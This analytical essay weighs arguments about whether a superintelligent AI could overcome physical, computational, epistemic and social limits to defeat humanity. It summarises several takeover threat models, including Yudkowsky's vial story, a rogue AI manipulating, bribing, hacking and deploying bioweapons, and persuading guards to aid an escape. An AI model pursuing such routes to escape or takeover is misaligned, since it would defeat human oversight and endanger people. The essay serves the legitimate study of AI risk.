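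The objection works against anyone who treats ignorance of an AI's limits as evidence that it has none, but that ignorance isn't evidence that the limits are low either. Newton could also learn a lot about the phone without understanding it. Within a day or two he would find that the battery runs down, and if he set it long divisions, he would find that it calculated faster than he did. Brooks's objection therefore applies best to systems that nobody can observe yet, which in 2017 included nearly all the AI that people feared. Brooks also wrote that AI was mostly stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as 50 years earlier. That is no longer true, and researchers can now measure many abilities that people could only speculate about then.

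### Yudkowsky's Victorians and aliens

Yudkowsky had already used lead and gold to make nearly the opposite point in *Recursion, Magic* (2008), which gives magic as the last of five reasons to expect a self-improving AI to advance in sudden jumps. By magic he means feats that earlier people could not have imagined. Victorians asked about the future would have described flying machines and gigantic engines, and a few visionaries might have suggested space travel, but nobody would have described nanotechnology. People in 1900 who tried to list what humanity would never do might have included turning lead into gold, which physicists did later that century. These surprises came from other humans, and Yudkowsky expects a smarter mind to surprise us more, as a gun would surprise a wolf.

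Brooks and Yudkowsky are both right about gold. Physicists can make it from other elements with a particle accelerator, though only in amounts too small to be worth anything, and no phone can make it. An argument about catastrophe needs to address both whether a feat is possible and whether a particular system can do it with the resources it has.

Yudkowsky concludes that people should expect "a significant probability of being surprised". That is reasonable, but it doesn't make any particular feat more likely than another. One reader of *Recursion, Magic* commented that people are poor at predicting which impossible-looking feats will happen, which is why crackpots everywhere appeal to the same history. Another thought that the prophets of 1900 would have got some limits right. Perpetual motion machines, for example, looked impossible then and still do. That reader quoted the physicist Arthur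 Eddington, who saw no hope for any theory that broke the second law of thermodynamics.

The essay also contains an example of self-improvement with a definite ceiling. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. Yudkowsky imagines one that works on its own code and becomes 20 per cent faster. The extra speed gives it time to find more improvements, but each round adds only a fifth as much as the round before:

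20% + 4% + 0.8% + … = 20% / (1 − 0.2) = 25%

A program that rewrites itself might look like magic to an outsider even if it can never become more than 25 per cent faster. Yudkowsky thinks a mind that understood its own design could do much better, because its improvements would also make it better at finding further improvements. He may be right, but that depends on how much each round of improvement adds, which we can't learn by calling the result magic.

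His story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humans in the position of the superintelligence. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars start to flicker in a code, one bit a second. The first 4,194,304 bits turn out to be a single picture, and the next picture arrives ten years later. From a handful of these pictures, scientists work out much of the physics of the universe that sent them. They also learn that the senders are slow and not very intelligent, and that the humans' own universe is probably a simulation on one of the senders' computers. The humans persuade the aliens to give them internet access, break into their networks, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The vials produce tiny machines that build better machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

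Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite hypothesis. Some people object that there is a theoretical limit to how much anyone can learn from a finite amount of data. He agrees that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks this limit is far above anything his fictional scientists achieved. He says people who hear that something is bounded assume the limit is close to the amounts they deal with in ordinary life. His counterexample is a supernova, which gives off a bounded amount of power that a fireproof suit still won't protect you from.

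The story is a good answer to anyone who expects us to be safe just because a limit exists. It doesn't show where the limit is, and no story could, because the author chooses how large the advantage will be. To fit half a billion years into three days, these humans have to think roughly 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, and they still need somebody to mix the vials.

Other writers do shift from one meaning of magic to the other. The blogger Scott Alexander described the move in an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025). When sober people point out that some of the feats predicted for superintelligence may be physically impossible, speculators reply that everything looks impossible to someone 800 IQ points too stupid to see how to do it. A chimpanzee up a tree might feel safe from humans because it doesn't know about arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. It would be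 wrong, but it doesn't follow that humans can do everything that would seem impossible to a chimpanzee. We can't bring a dead chimpanzee back to life, for instance, or fly a helicopter where there is no air. The speculators' reply shows that "it looks impossible to me" is weak evidence, but it doesn't answer someone who has a specific physical reason for thinking a feat impossible.

Descriptions of AI can also shift from superhuman to nearly unlimited power without any argument. The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as calling superintelligent AI "something approaching absolute power". Legg later co-wrote the paper discussed above, which says such an AI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

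### How little it takes to seem magical

The most down-to-earth defence of the comparison is *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a June 2025 post by a writer who goes by Expertium. It responds to someone who argued that, since intelligence is not magic, a superintelligent AI could do nothing very strange. Expertium accepts that no amount of intelligence can override the laws of physics, then gives five examples of people who have done things most of us would have thought impossible. Readers offered more ordinary explanations for most of the examples.

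| Person | Feat | Readers' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trevor Rainbolt, who plays GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a photograph was taken | Named Indonesia from a picture of blue sky and Jordan from its pavement | Years of deliberate practice, and a video that shows only his best guesses |
| Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, drug trafficker | Ran a drug empire from prison | His brother ran it, and associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the staff |
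| Stephen Wiltshire, artist | Drew New York accurately, down to the windows, after 20 minutes in a helicopter | Exceptional memory, which any camera has |
| Magnus Carlsen, chess champion | Played ten people at once while blindfolded | Strong players already picture positions in their heads |
| Chris Voss, FBI negotiator | Talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering by phone | Surrender is often in the interest of robbers whom the police have surrounded |

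These explanations don't all count against the post in the same way. An AI can practise far more than Rainbolt and remember more than Wiltshire, so it may well be able to match feats that practice and memory explain. But it would have to acquire money and loyal associates like Guzmán's before it could use them. Expertium conceded that an AI confined to a computer would have no money for bribes but doubted that this would make much difference. One reader offered the better example of Sergey Nechayev, a 19th-century Russian revolutionary who won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. He never escaped, because the group was planning to assassinate the Tsar and didn't want a prison break to interfere. Voss's success may not carry over to harder cases, because it is easier to talk people into what is good for them than into their own ruin.

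Another reader argued that the main worry is an AI with all such skills at once, running in as many copies as its owner can pay for. That would be more formidable than any of the five people. Somebody else replied that the skills in the post are less useful than they look, because anyone can already photograph a skyline or consult a chess engine, and doing so hasn't given them great power. The post shows that our sense of what is impossible is a poor guide to what a skilled mind can do. It leaves open how much an AI with a collection of such skills would achieve against people trying to stop it.

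### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People who argue that AI could defeat humanity are often asked to explain exactly how, and many answer with an analogy to chess. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it "futile" to try to anticipate how a superintelligence might escape our control. They argue that we can't predict the moves a superhuman chess program will use to beat us, although we know with certainty that it will win. Likewise, we can't predict exactly what a misaligned superintelligence would do, and it might get around our countermeasures in ways we didn't foresee.

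The reasoning about probability is sound, because a win can be likely even if each way of winning is unlikely. Suppose an AI had 20 independent routes to some goal, each with a 3 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 per cent. Being unable to name the winning route therefore doesn't refute the claim that an AI could win. But the calculation depends on the routes being independent. If all 20 required a laboratory and the AI couldn't get one, they would all fail.

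We can judge chess engines by their results, without counting routes. Strong engines have repeatedly beaten strong humans, and their ratings summarize a huge number of games. No such record exists for superintelligences competing with humanity. The closest evidence Bengio, Cohen and colleagues offer is the history of unequal conflicts, in which the weaker human group has usually fared badly and invasive species have displaced native ones. These cases are relevant, but the human conflicts among them were between groups of unequal power, so they don't show whether an AI that began with more intelligence but much less power would win.

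Chess players start with the same pieces, but an AI in conflict with humanity would start without an army or territory, on computers that people own. That is more like starting a game with fewer pieces than the opponent. Chess also has fixed rules. Outside chess, people can change the rules or switch off the power, and an AI can do things that nobody thought to forbid. The lack of fixed rules makes the result harder to predict, but it doesn't clearly favour either side.

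An AI might still beat humanity without these conditions, but our confidence about chess doesn't transfer, so anyone defending the argument needs separate evidence that the AI's advantages would outweigh its disadvantages.

Even in chess, the engine's play is less mysterious than the argument suggests. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) notes that experts can follow most of the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and can often understand the strange ones after playing out a few variations. Go is a better example for the argument's defenders. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, helped by a move that astonished experts, the 37th of the second game. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a collection of forum notes, Davidmanheim asks whether AI would approach problems with far more options, such as designing a virus, with intuitions like move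 37 or mostly by memorising positions and looking further ahead, as in chess endgames. Such intuitions could lead it to designs that humans cannot understand. If it relied mostly on memory and looking ahead, extra intelligence would help less, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) offers a proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence. Anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this shows that nobody can predict all its decisions. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen. The paper also acknowledges that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

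Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make predictions of this general kind right after calling the attempt futile. They expect a rogue superintelligence to plan carefully and gather resources and skills, then gain influence by manipulating public opinion, bribing people and hacking, and finally disempower humanity, perhaps with engineered bioweapons. This outline is useful because even surprising plans often require familiar steps. Whatever an AI intends to do with a pathogen, somebody or something has to make it, and people can guard laboratories and check DNA orders without knowing the rest of the plan.

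### Unfalsifiable stories

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a complaint much like Brooks's, directed at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that year. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they open by noting that their critics expect this work to destroy the world. They consider a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI, and none that anyone can test on earlier systems. They don't ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They compare the book to theology because it reasons at length about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist and explains them through parables.

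They also reject the book's sharp division between an AI too weak to kill us and one that nobody could stop. They point out that Microsoft is somewhere in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can observe problems and correct them.

Part of the book is a story in which an AI causes human extinction. According to the book's online *Resources for Part II*, the story "isn't a prediction", and the future could go in many other ways. This is consistent with the idea that an outcome can be likely even if each route to it is unlikely, and it would be unfair to dismiss the book because one detail of the story seems improbable. But it also means that events that differ from the story aren't evidence against the book's conclusion, so the conclusion has to be tested in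 some other way.

Replying to a reader's post of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. A lack of present evidence would then not refute such an argument. This is true when the argument is valid and its premises are well supported. But the premise that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity is a claim about the world, which logic alone can't establish.

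S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, responded to the critics almost paragraph by paragraph. Barnett and colleagues had argued that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answered that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. That is a fair reply, but it means both sides predict the same behavior from weak systems, so the fact that today's AI hasn't tried to seize power can't settle who is right. A useful test needs a result on which the two sides disagree, and such a result is hard to find. That doesn't make the pessimists wrong, but it is a reason to doubt anyone on either side who is nearly certain.

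Michael Nielsen, a scientist who takes the risk seriously, gave reasons why the debate is so hard to settle. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he set out three persuasion paradoxes:

1. The most convincing argument would describe a detailed, workable path to extinction, and publishing one would help to bring extinction about. Nielsen recalls an investor who complained that the pessimists never explain convincingly how things will go wrong. He sympathises, but he thinks the vagueness is something to celebrate.
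2. A strong enough argument would lead people to prevent the disaster, and so would make its own prediction false.
3. By definition, any path that people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence. Novelists have a similar problem when they write about characters far smarter than themselves.

Nielsen doesn't treat the paradoxes as evidence of danger, since they would hold whether or not the fears were justified. A person with a real recipe for catastrophe and a person with none would both decline to publish one. Showing the details in confidence to experts who can check them partly avoids the first paradox. The third paradox is a problem only for arguments that depend on superhuman intelligence. If people can describe a workable path to catastrophe in detail, then catastrophe requires less capability than many critics suppose, which strengthens the argument for risk.

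### A version that could fail

Nielsen also noticed that people naturally become sceptical when others credit AI with godlike abilities, so he split the claim into two questions. He first asks whether a "recipe for ruin" exists, such as a way for a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to build something that would destroy the world. This question is about physics and present technology rather than AI. If such a recipe may exist, he then asks whether a superintelligence could find it. He suspects that it could, but he grants that AI might greatly speed up science and still leave such recipes undiscovered. Readers can therefore judge whether the danger exists separately from whether an AI could find it.

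A testable claim about the AI's abilities would predict how often the AI succeeds at a stated task under stated conditions. Readers discussing Expertium's post have already moved toward such claims about Rainbolt. They stopped debating whether his guesses were magical and compared scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4,085 points out of 5,000 on a version of GeoGuessr that doesn't allow the player to look around, and Expertium put Rainbolt's best level at 4,700 to 4,800. Another reader pointed out that AI systems trained specially for the game had been beating Rainbolt for years.

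A claim about loss of control could take the same form. Someone might predict that by a certain date, an AI with $10,000 and a week will get past a cloud company's identity checks in at least 30 of 100 attempts while staff are watching for it. If it succeeded only 10 times, the prediction would be false, and pointing out that we don't understand how powerful AI will be wouldn't change that.

Repeating such tests as models improve could also distinguish between the two views. Those who think superintelligence will find a way around almost any obstacle should expect defences that stop today's models to fail against later ones, even if defenders strengthen them in the meantime. Those who expect firm limits should be able to name some defences that will hold. Barnett and colleagues should expect corrections that work on one generation of models to remain useful for the next, while Yudkowsky and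 Soares expect them to fail once a model is strong enough to resist.

Nobody can safely test the last step, an actual takeover. Betting on it is also awkward, because a pessimist who won would have no use for the money. Two users of the Effective Altruism Forum tried to solve this in the discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The sceptic would pay the pessimist $1,000 immediately. If the world survived to the end of 2034, the pessimist would pay back $2,000, increased in proportion to the rise in global share prices since the bet.

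## Limits that apply to any intelligence

Critics who think even a superintelligence would face firm limits usually point to chaos, the difficulty of certain computations, the need for knowledge that can't be gained by thinking, or the slow pace of society. The limits from chaos and computation come from physics and mathematics, so they would apply to any mind. The claims about knowledge and society are less certain, but they may matter more, because an AI would have to deal with people long before it reached the limits of physics.

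### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could know the future with the same certainty as the past. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, used pinball to explain why no superintelligence could do this. Some systems are chaotic, so a tiny error in what you know about their present state grows exponentially, and you can predict their future even approximately for only a short time.

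Heninger's pinball table has three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and separated by gaps L of 5 cm, and a ball that bounces between them without friction. Two possible paths for the ball start out parallel, a tiny distance d apart. They meet a disk at slightly different points, where the directions the surface faces differ by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so the paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An error the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and nobody can then predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

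Better instruments help surprisingly little. Suppose an error starts at size δ and grows at a rate λ, so that after a time t it is δe^(λt). A forecast stops being useful once the error reaches the largest size we can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring 1,000 times better replaces δ with δ/1,000, and the new horizon is

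(1/λ) ln(1,000Δ/δ) = T + ln(1,000)/λ ≈ T + 6.9/λ

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the prediction by the same amount. In pinball, an error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce (λ is ln 5, or about 1.6), so instruments 1,000 times better add about four bounces. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces, and one who could place it to within the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, could predict about 12.

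No one can get around this limit with finer measurements, because under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. A superintelligence with better cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than we can, but not the twentieth.

Whether chaos protects people from an AI depends on what the AI would need to predict. AI Impacts points out that many skills depend on predicting the results of each available choice, and that the ceiling on skill is low where this means predicting chaotic motion. People may be partly chaotic. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic noise enough to change decisions. If it does, no AI could predict exactly what someone will say tomorrow afternoon, or steer one person precisely for months. But manipulating people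 doesn't require exact prediction, since con artists succeed without predicting their victims' every word.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Heninger that someone with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for a plan, not for predictions of unpredictable things, and it would choose a plan that didn't depend on such predictions. Professional pinball players already do this, as Heninger describes. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. Byrnes also objected to treating omniscience and headroom above human ability as one question. He imagines an AI that could match 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, thinking at 100 times human speed and working through trillions of robot bodies. Such an AI would be far more capable than humanity is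 now without being omniscient.

Another reply, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, argues that if chaos prevented the prediction that planning requires, humans couldn't plan either. Defenders of the argument from chaos could answer that humans have already found nearly all the world's regularities, leaving only chaos for an AI, but this is hard to show and would imply that human science is almost finished. The reply adds that outside control can make some chaotic systems predictable. For example, a fast enough vibration will hold a double pendulum upright.

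Control is harder than that example suggests because someone has to keep watching the system and correcting it, and other people may be working against those corrections. John von Neumann reportedly hoped around 1950 that computers would let us control the unstable parts of the weather, which we still can't do.

Unpredictability protects people best when they create it on purpose. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die will on average win, lose and draw a third of the rounds each, whether the opponent is a child or a superintelligence. A guard who picks patrol times at random has a similar advantage because there is no schedule for a burglar to work out, though the burglar may still be able to see when the guard has just walked past.

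### Computation

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. It belongs to NP if someone can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if nobody can find one quickly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a method of finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

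Fortnow believes that no such method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved this. If he is right, the limit applies to every computer. It may also seem to limit what AI can do, because many useful tasks, such as planning routes and proving theorems, involve problems of this kind. Keith Adams argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that fears of superintelligence rest on intuitions about a word with no technical definition, and that computational hardness is a firmer basis for thinking about what AI can do.

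Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, had already collected and criticized arguments of this sort in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. In one of them, the writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI, so self-improvement would fail. Gwern answers that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort. Naam's model also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but the AI could use more for the next improvement.

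Gwern objects more broadly that hardness results typically describe the work required to solve the worst case of a fully general problem exactly, which people rarely need to do. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, which is accurate enough for a delivery company. People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that can't see as well as a human worker can find its way if somebody puts barcodes on the floor.

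*10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point about general, deterministic solutions and concludes that complexity theory implies nothing practical about the bounds on AI or human ability. That goes slightly too far, since engineers can sometimes learn from the theory that they should stop looking for an exact method. But the theory doesn't compare one problem-solver with another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, observes that robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly to defeat humanity. They would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than our imperfect ones.

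In October 2026, AI showed that one of these supposed limits had never existed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. There are 2^n choices to try. The hypothesis held that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly

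2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where O allows for a constant factor. As n increases, that exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so no constant c will do. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis independently. One of its internal Claude models had found the core of the algorithm on October 16, without human input, while producing 14 million tokens (pieces of words).

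Researchers had used the hypothesis, and a stronger version that fails if the original does, to argue that many other problems are hard. One such result implied that no method of finding groups of k mutual friends, as in the Facebook example, could do much better than trying the groups one by one. These results have lost their support, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true. The algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT produces far too many variables. It also doesn't come close to settling whether P equals NP.

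OpenAI's algorithm is also useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated how large an input has to be before the algorithm does more than try every possibility. The answer is 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Programs that rely on older methods routinely solve enormous problems, though they have no such guarantee for the worst case. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a formula with nearly 20 million variables in under 15 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into a formula. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the standard practical method.

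The same gap between theory and practice could exist for P versus NP. Fortnow notes that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or P might differ from NP while existing programs handled every case we care about. We wouldn't learn much from either result about whether an AI could outwit a government. The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does count against relying on an unproved limit, since many experts had built on this one for a quarter of a century. Fortnow doesn't expect people or machines to settle P versus NP in his lifetime, but one of his readers objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months.

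Computational hardness protects people most directly in cryptography, where the defender chooses the problem. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion keys a second would take about 10 trillion years. Unless somebody finds a flaw in the cipher, a superintelligence without the key can't decrypt the data any more than anyone else can. But attackers usually bypass the cipher. Gwern lists US National Security Agency methods revealed by Edward Snowden's leaks, including intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs, tapping private cables between data centres, and obtaining keys by legal order.

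### Knowledge and experiment

In his 2026 essay *2023 Or, Why I am Not a Doomer*, Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, doubts that a superintelligence could take over the world. He strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within ten years. But he defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, and someone with that ability may still lack the data. Aristotle was surely more intelligent than Ball is, he writes, but Ball would do better in a biology exam. He also argues that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, brought up by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would not grow up to invent all of modern science.

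Ball borrows an idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach the result faster than the process itself. Ball thinks no intelligence could look at a map of a dry, mountainous planet that is about to get an atmosphere and rain and predict exactly where the rivers and lakes will be in 50 years. It would have to wait and see. Cells, ecosystems and economies are complex systems too, and people mostly learn about them by trying things, which takes time and money.

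Ball also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered among many people and much of it is not written down. The chip maker Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) holds knowledge that no single employee has, and some of its information is illegal to publish. An AI that had read the whole internet would not have read this information. Ball concludes that taking over the world involves too many steps that need money, hidden knowledge and dealings with unpredictable systems, often under human supervision. He bases his confidence on the combination of these obstacles, and he still thinks that people might use AI to cause catastrophes.

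Ball's facts are mostly right, but the tasks he calls impossible are much harder than a takeover would be. People built civilisations beside rivers even though nobody can predict a river's exact course 50 years ahead. One reader of Ball's essay made this objection by pointing out that people build the machines that print the finest computer chips, which are among the most complicated things anyone makes, without foreseeing the future or deriving physics from first principles. An AI that could do every job in the economy would therefore not need those powers either. The reader also pointed to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over using ordinary politics, large-scale factory building, and biological weapons. He agreed with Ball that takeover is unlikely while AI systems can't do all the work in the economy, because they could not support themselves afterwards. They still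 disagree about whether AI will get that far.

Another reply to Ball compares today's AI to a tiger cub, which anyone deciding whether to keep should picture in a year's time. By then, AI may be running factories, laboratories and parts of the armed forces because people put it there, and it would need only to be better than people, not all-powerful. The reply particularly weakens the argument from scattered knowledge. An AI that had worked beside TSMC's engineers for five years might know more of the company's unwritten methods than any employee, whereas one confined to its data centre would know none of them. The obstacles Ball describes are therefore greatest for a new system acting alone and smaller for one that businesses already use everywhere.

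Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks in his 2024 essay Machines of Loving Grace how much more gets done if intelligence increases and everything else stays the same, just as economists ask how much more a farm will produce if it gets more workers but no more land. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence and lists five things that could limit them: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. Like Kelly, he gives particle physics as an example of missing data.

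A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much such bottlenecks matter. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and an AI thinks s times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for cells, animals and patients. Then f, the fraction of time spent thinking, is 0.4. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave six years of waiting, so the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. If an AI also designed better experiments that cut the waiting to a quarter, the drug would take a year and a half, about 6.7 times as fast as before.

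Amodei expects intelligence to gradually loosen many of these bottlenecks in this way, but never the laws of physics. He predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years' progress in biology within five to ten years, so even greatly accelerated progress would take years.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the need for experiments to slow a superintelligence down much less than Ball does. In their view, it would learn more from each result, run many tests at once, and look for approaches that give an answer quickly. The two sides differ most over the trial and error needed to build molecular machines. Nobody can settle the matter in general, because it depends on how much of the waiting in a given project comes from natural processes, such as the slow growth of a cell culture, and how much comes from human inefficiency, such as a badly designed study. Ball also wants automated laboratories that run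 thousands of experiments in parallel, and if governments and companies build them, one of the limits he describes will be weaker.

### Society

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has little room to exceed human performance at some important skills. They accept that AI can far outperform people at chess, but they think forecasting political events, such as elections, involves a large irreducible error, because the outcome depends partly on chance and on facts nobody has. They predict that AI will not forecast these events meaningfully better than trained people, particularly people working in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

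Some forecasting error is irreducible. If a scandal that hasn't happened yet will decide an election, no amount of thought will reveal the winner. But that doesn't tell us how close the best human forecasters are to the limit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in his forecasting tournaments that a small group of amateurs could reliably beat most others, so ordinary people, at least, are well short of it. The prediction about trained teams is a reasonable guess and can be tested against events. The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, since experiments mostly measure changes of opinion and not whether people will act to their own ruin.

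A low ceiling on forecasting would also protect people less than it might seem, because someone who can influence an event doesn't have to forecast it as an outsider would. A party that spends heavily in a close district may not know who would have won otherwise. An AI with money and staff could do the same, though it would still face the other side's campaign and any limit on persuasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that new technology changes society only when people reorganise their work around it, which can take decades. Factories got little from electricity until their owners stopped arranging machines around a central steam engine and redesigned the buildings. This limit is real, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made it central to their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and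 take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

Their essay sorts opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. Technological determinists take only the potential seriously, because they imagine that an all-powerful superintelligence would remove every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. They use Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example, which is a little unfair because his essay lists the bottlenecks at length. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously, treating existing institutions as fixed and wanting technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues count themselves among those who take both seriously. When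 told that clinical trials will slow down new drugs, they ask whether somebody could speed up the trials.

They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is easy to check because a computer can verify the proof. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models, which is sensible because such failures may not last long.

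Slow institutions offer more protection when an AI needs their cooperation. Clinical trials delay a company's new drug but not a terrorist's pathogen, and a hacker can use a new program the day it comes out, even if hospitals may take ten years to adopt a new system. Slow adoption reduces how much power people hand over to AI, so it gives some protection against a gradual loss of control. It gives much less against an attack, and it can slow the defenders down too. This may be why Kapoor and colleagues want resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become central to managing AI's risks.

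### Limits that bind both sides

All of these limits count against the idea of a machine that can do everything. But a limit that applies to both AI and people doesn't by itself decide who would win a conflict between them, and it doesn't favour the AI. People start with the power stations, laboratories and armies, so they gain from the limit if intelligence has diminishing returns without those resources. To show that AI could not win, a critic would have to find something that the AI needs to do, that the limit rules out, and that its opponents don't need to do. Encryption sometimes works like this, because the attacker needs to break the cipher while the defender only needs to keep the key secret.

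A limit that applies to any intelligence is often well above what either side in a conflict needs. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, neither side in June 1944 could forecast the weather a month ahead, but the Allies needed a forecast only about a day and a half ahead to choose a day calm enough to land in Normandy. Their forecasters saw a short break coming in the storms. The Germans, who had fewer reports from the Atlantic, expected the bad weather to continue, and Field Marshal Rommel went home for his wife's birthday.

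## Omnipotence as a test of whether an AI is safe

Imagining that an AI is omnipotent can help a designer find faults in it, although no AI will be omnipotent. *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Yudkowsky, 2016) proposes this test. The designer supposes that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it, then asks whether disaster would follow. If the AI might act destructively, the designer should treat this as a bug, even if the real AI will never be nearly that powerful.

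An AI without perfect values can still pass the test if it fails safely, for instance by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself until a person has looked into it. The unbounded capability is a supposition, like the frictionless surfaces in physics problems, not an estimate of how capable AI will become.

### Why weakness is a poor safeguard

The reasoning behind the test has four steps:

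1. If an AI would cause a disaster given unlimited knowledge and power, it behaves well now only because it doesn't know enough or can't do enough.
2. That weakness may not last. Developers retrain their systems and give them new tools, and an AI may find an option that nobody had thought of.
3. Weakness is hard to measure. Tests mostly establish what a model can do at least, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can be very confident of an upper limit on an advanced AI's power.
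4. Designers should therefore change the AI so that its safety doesn't depend on guesses about what it can't do.

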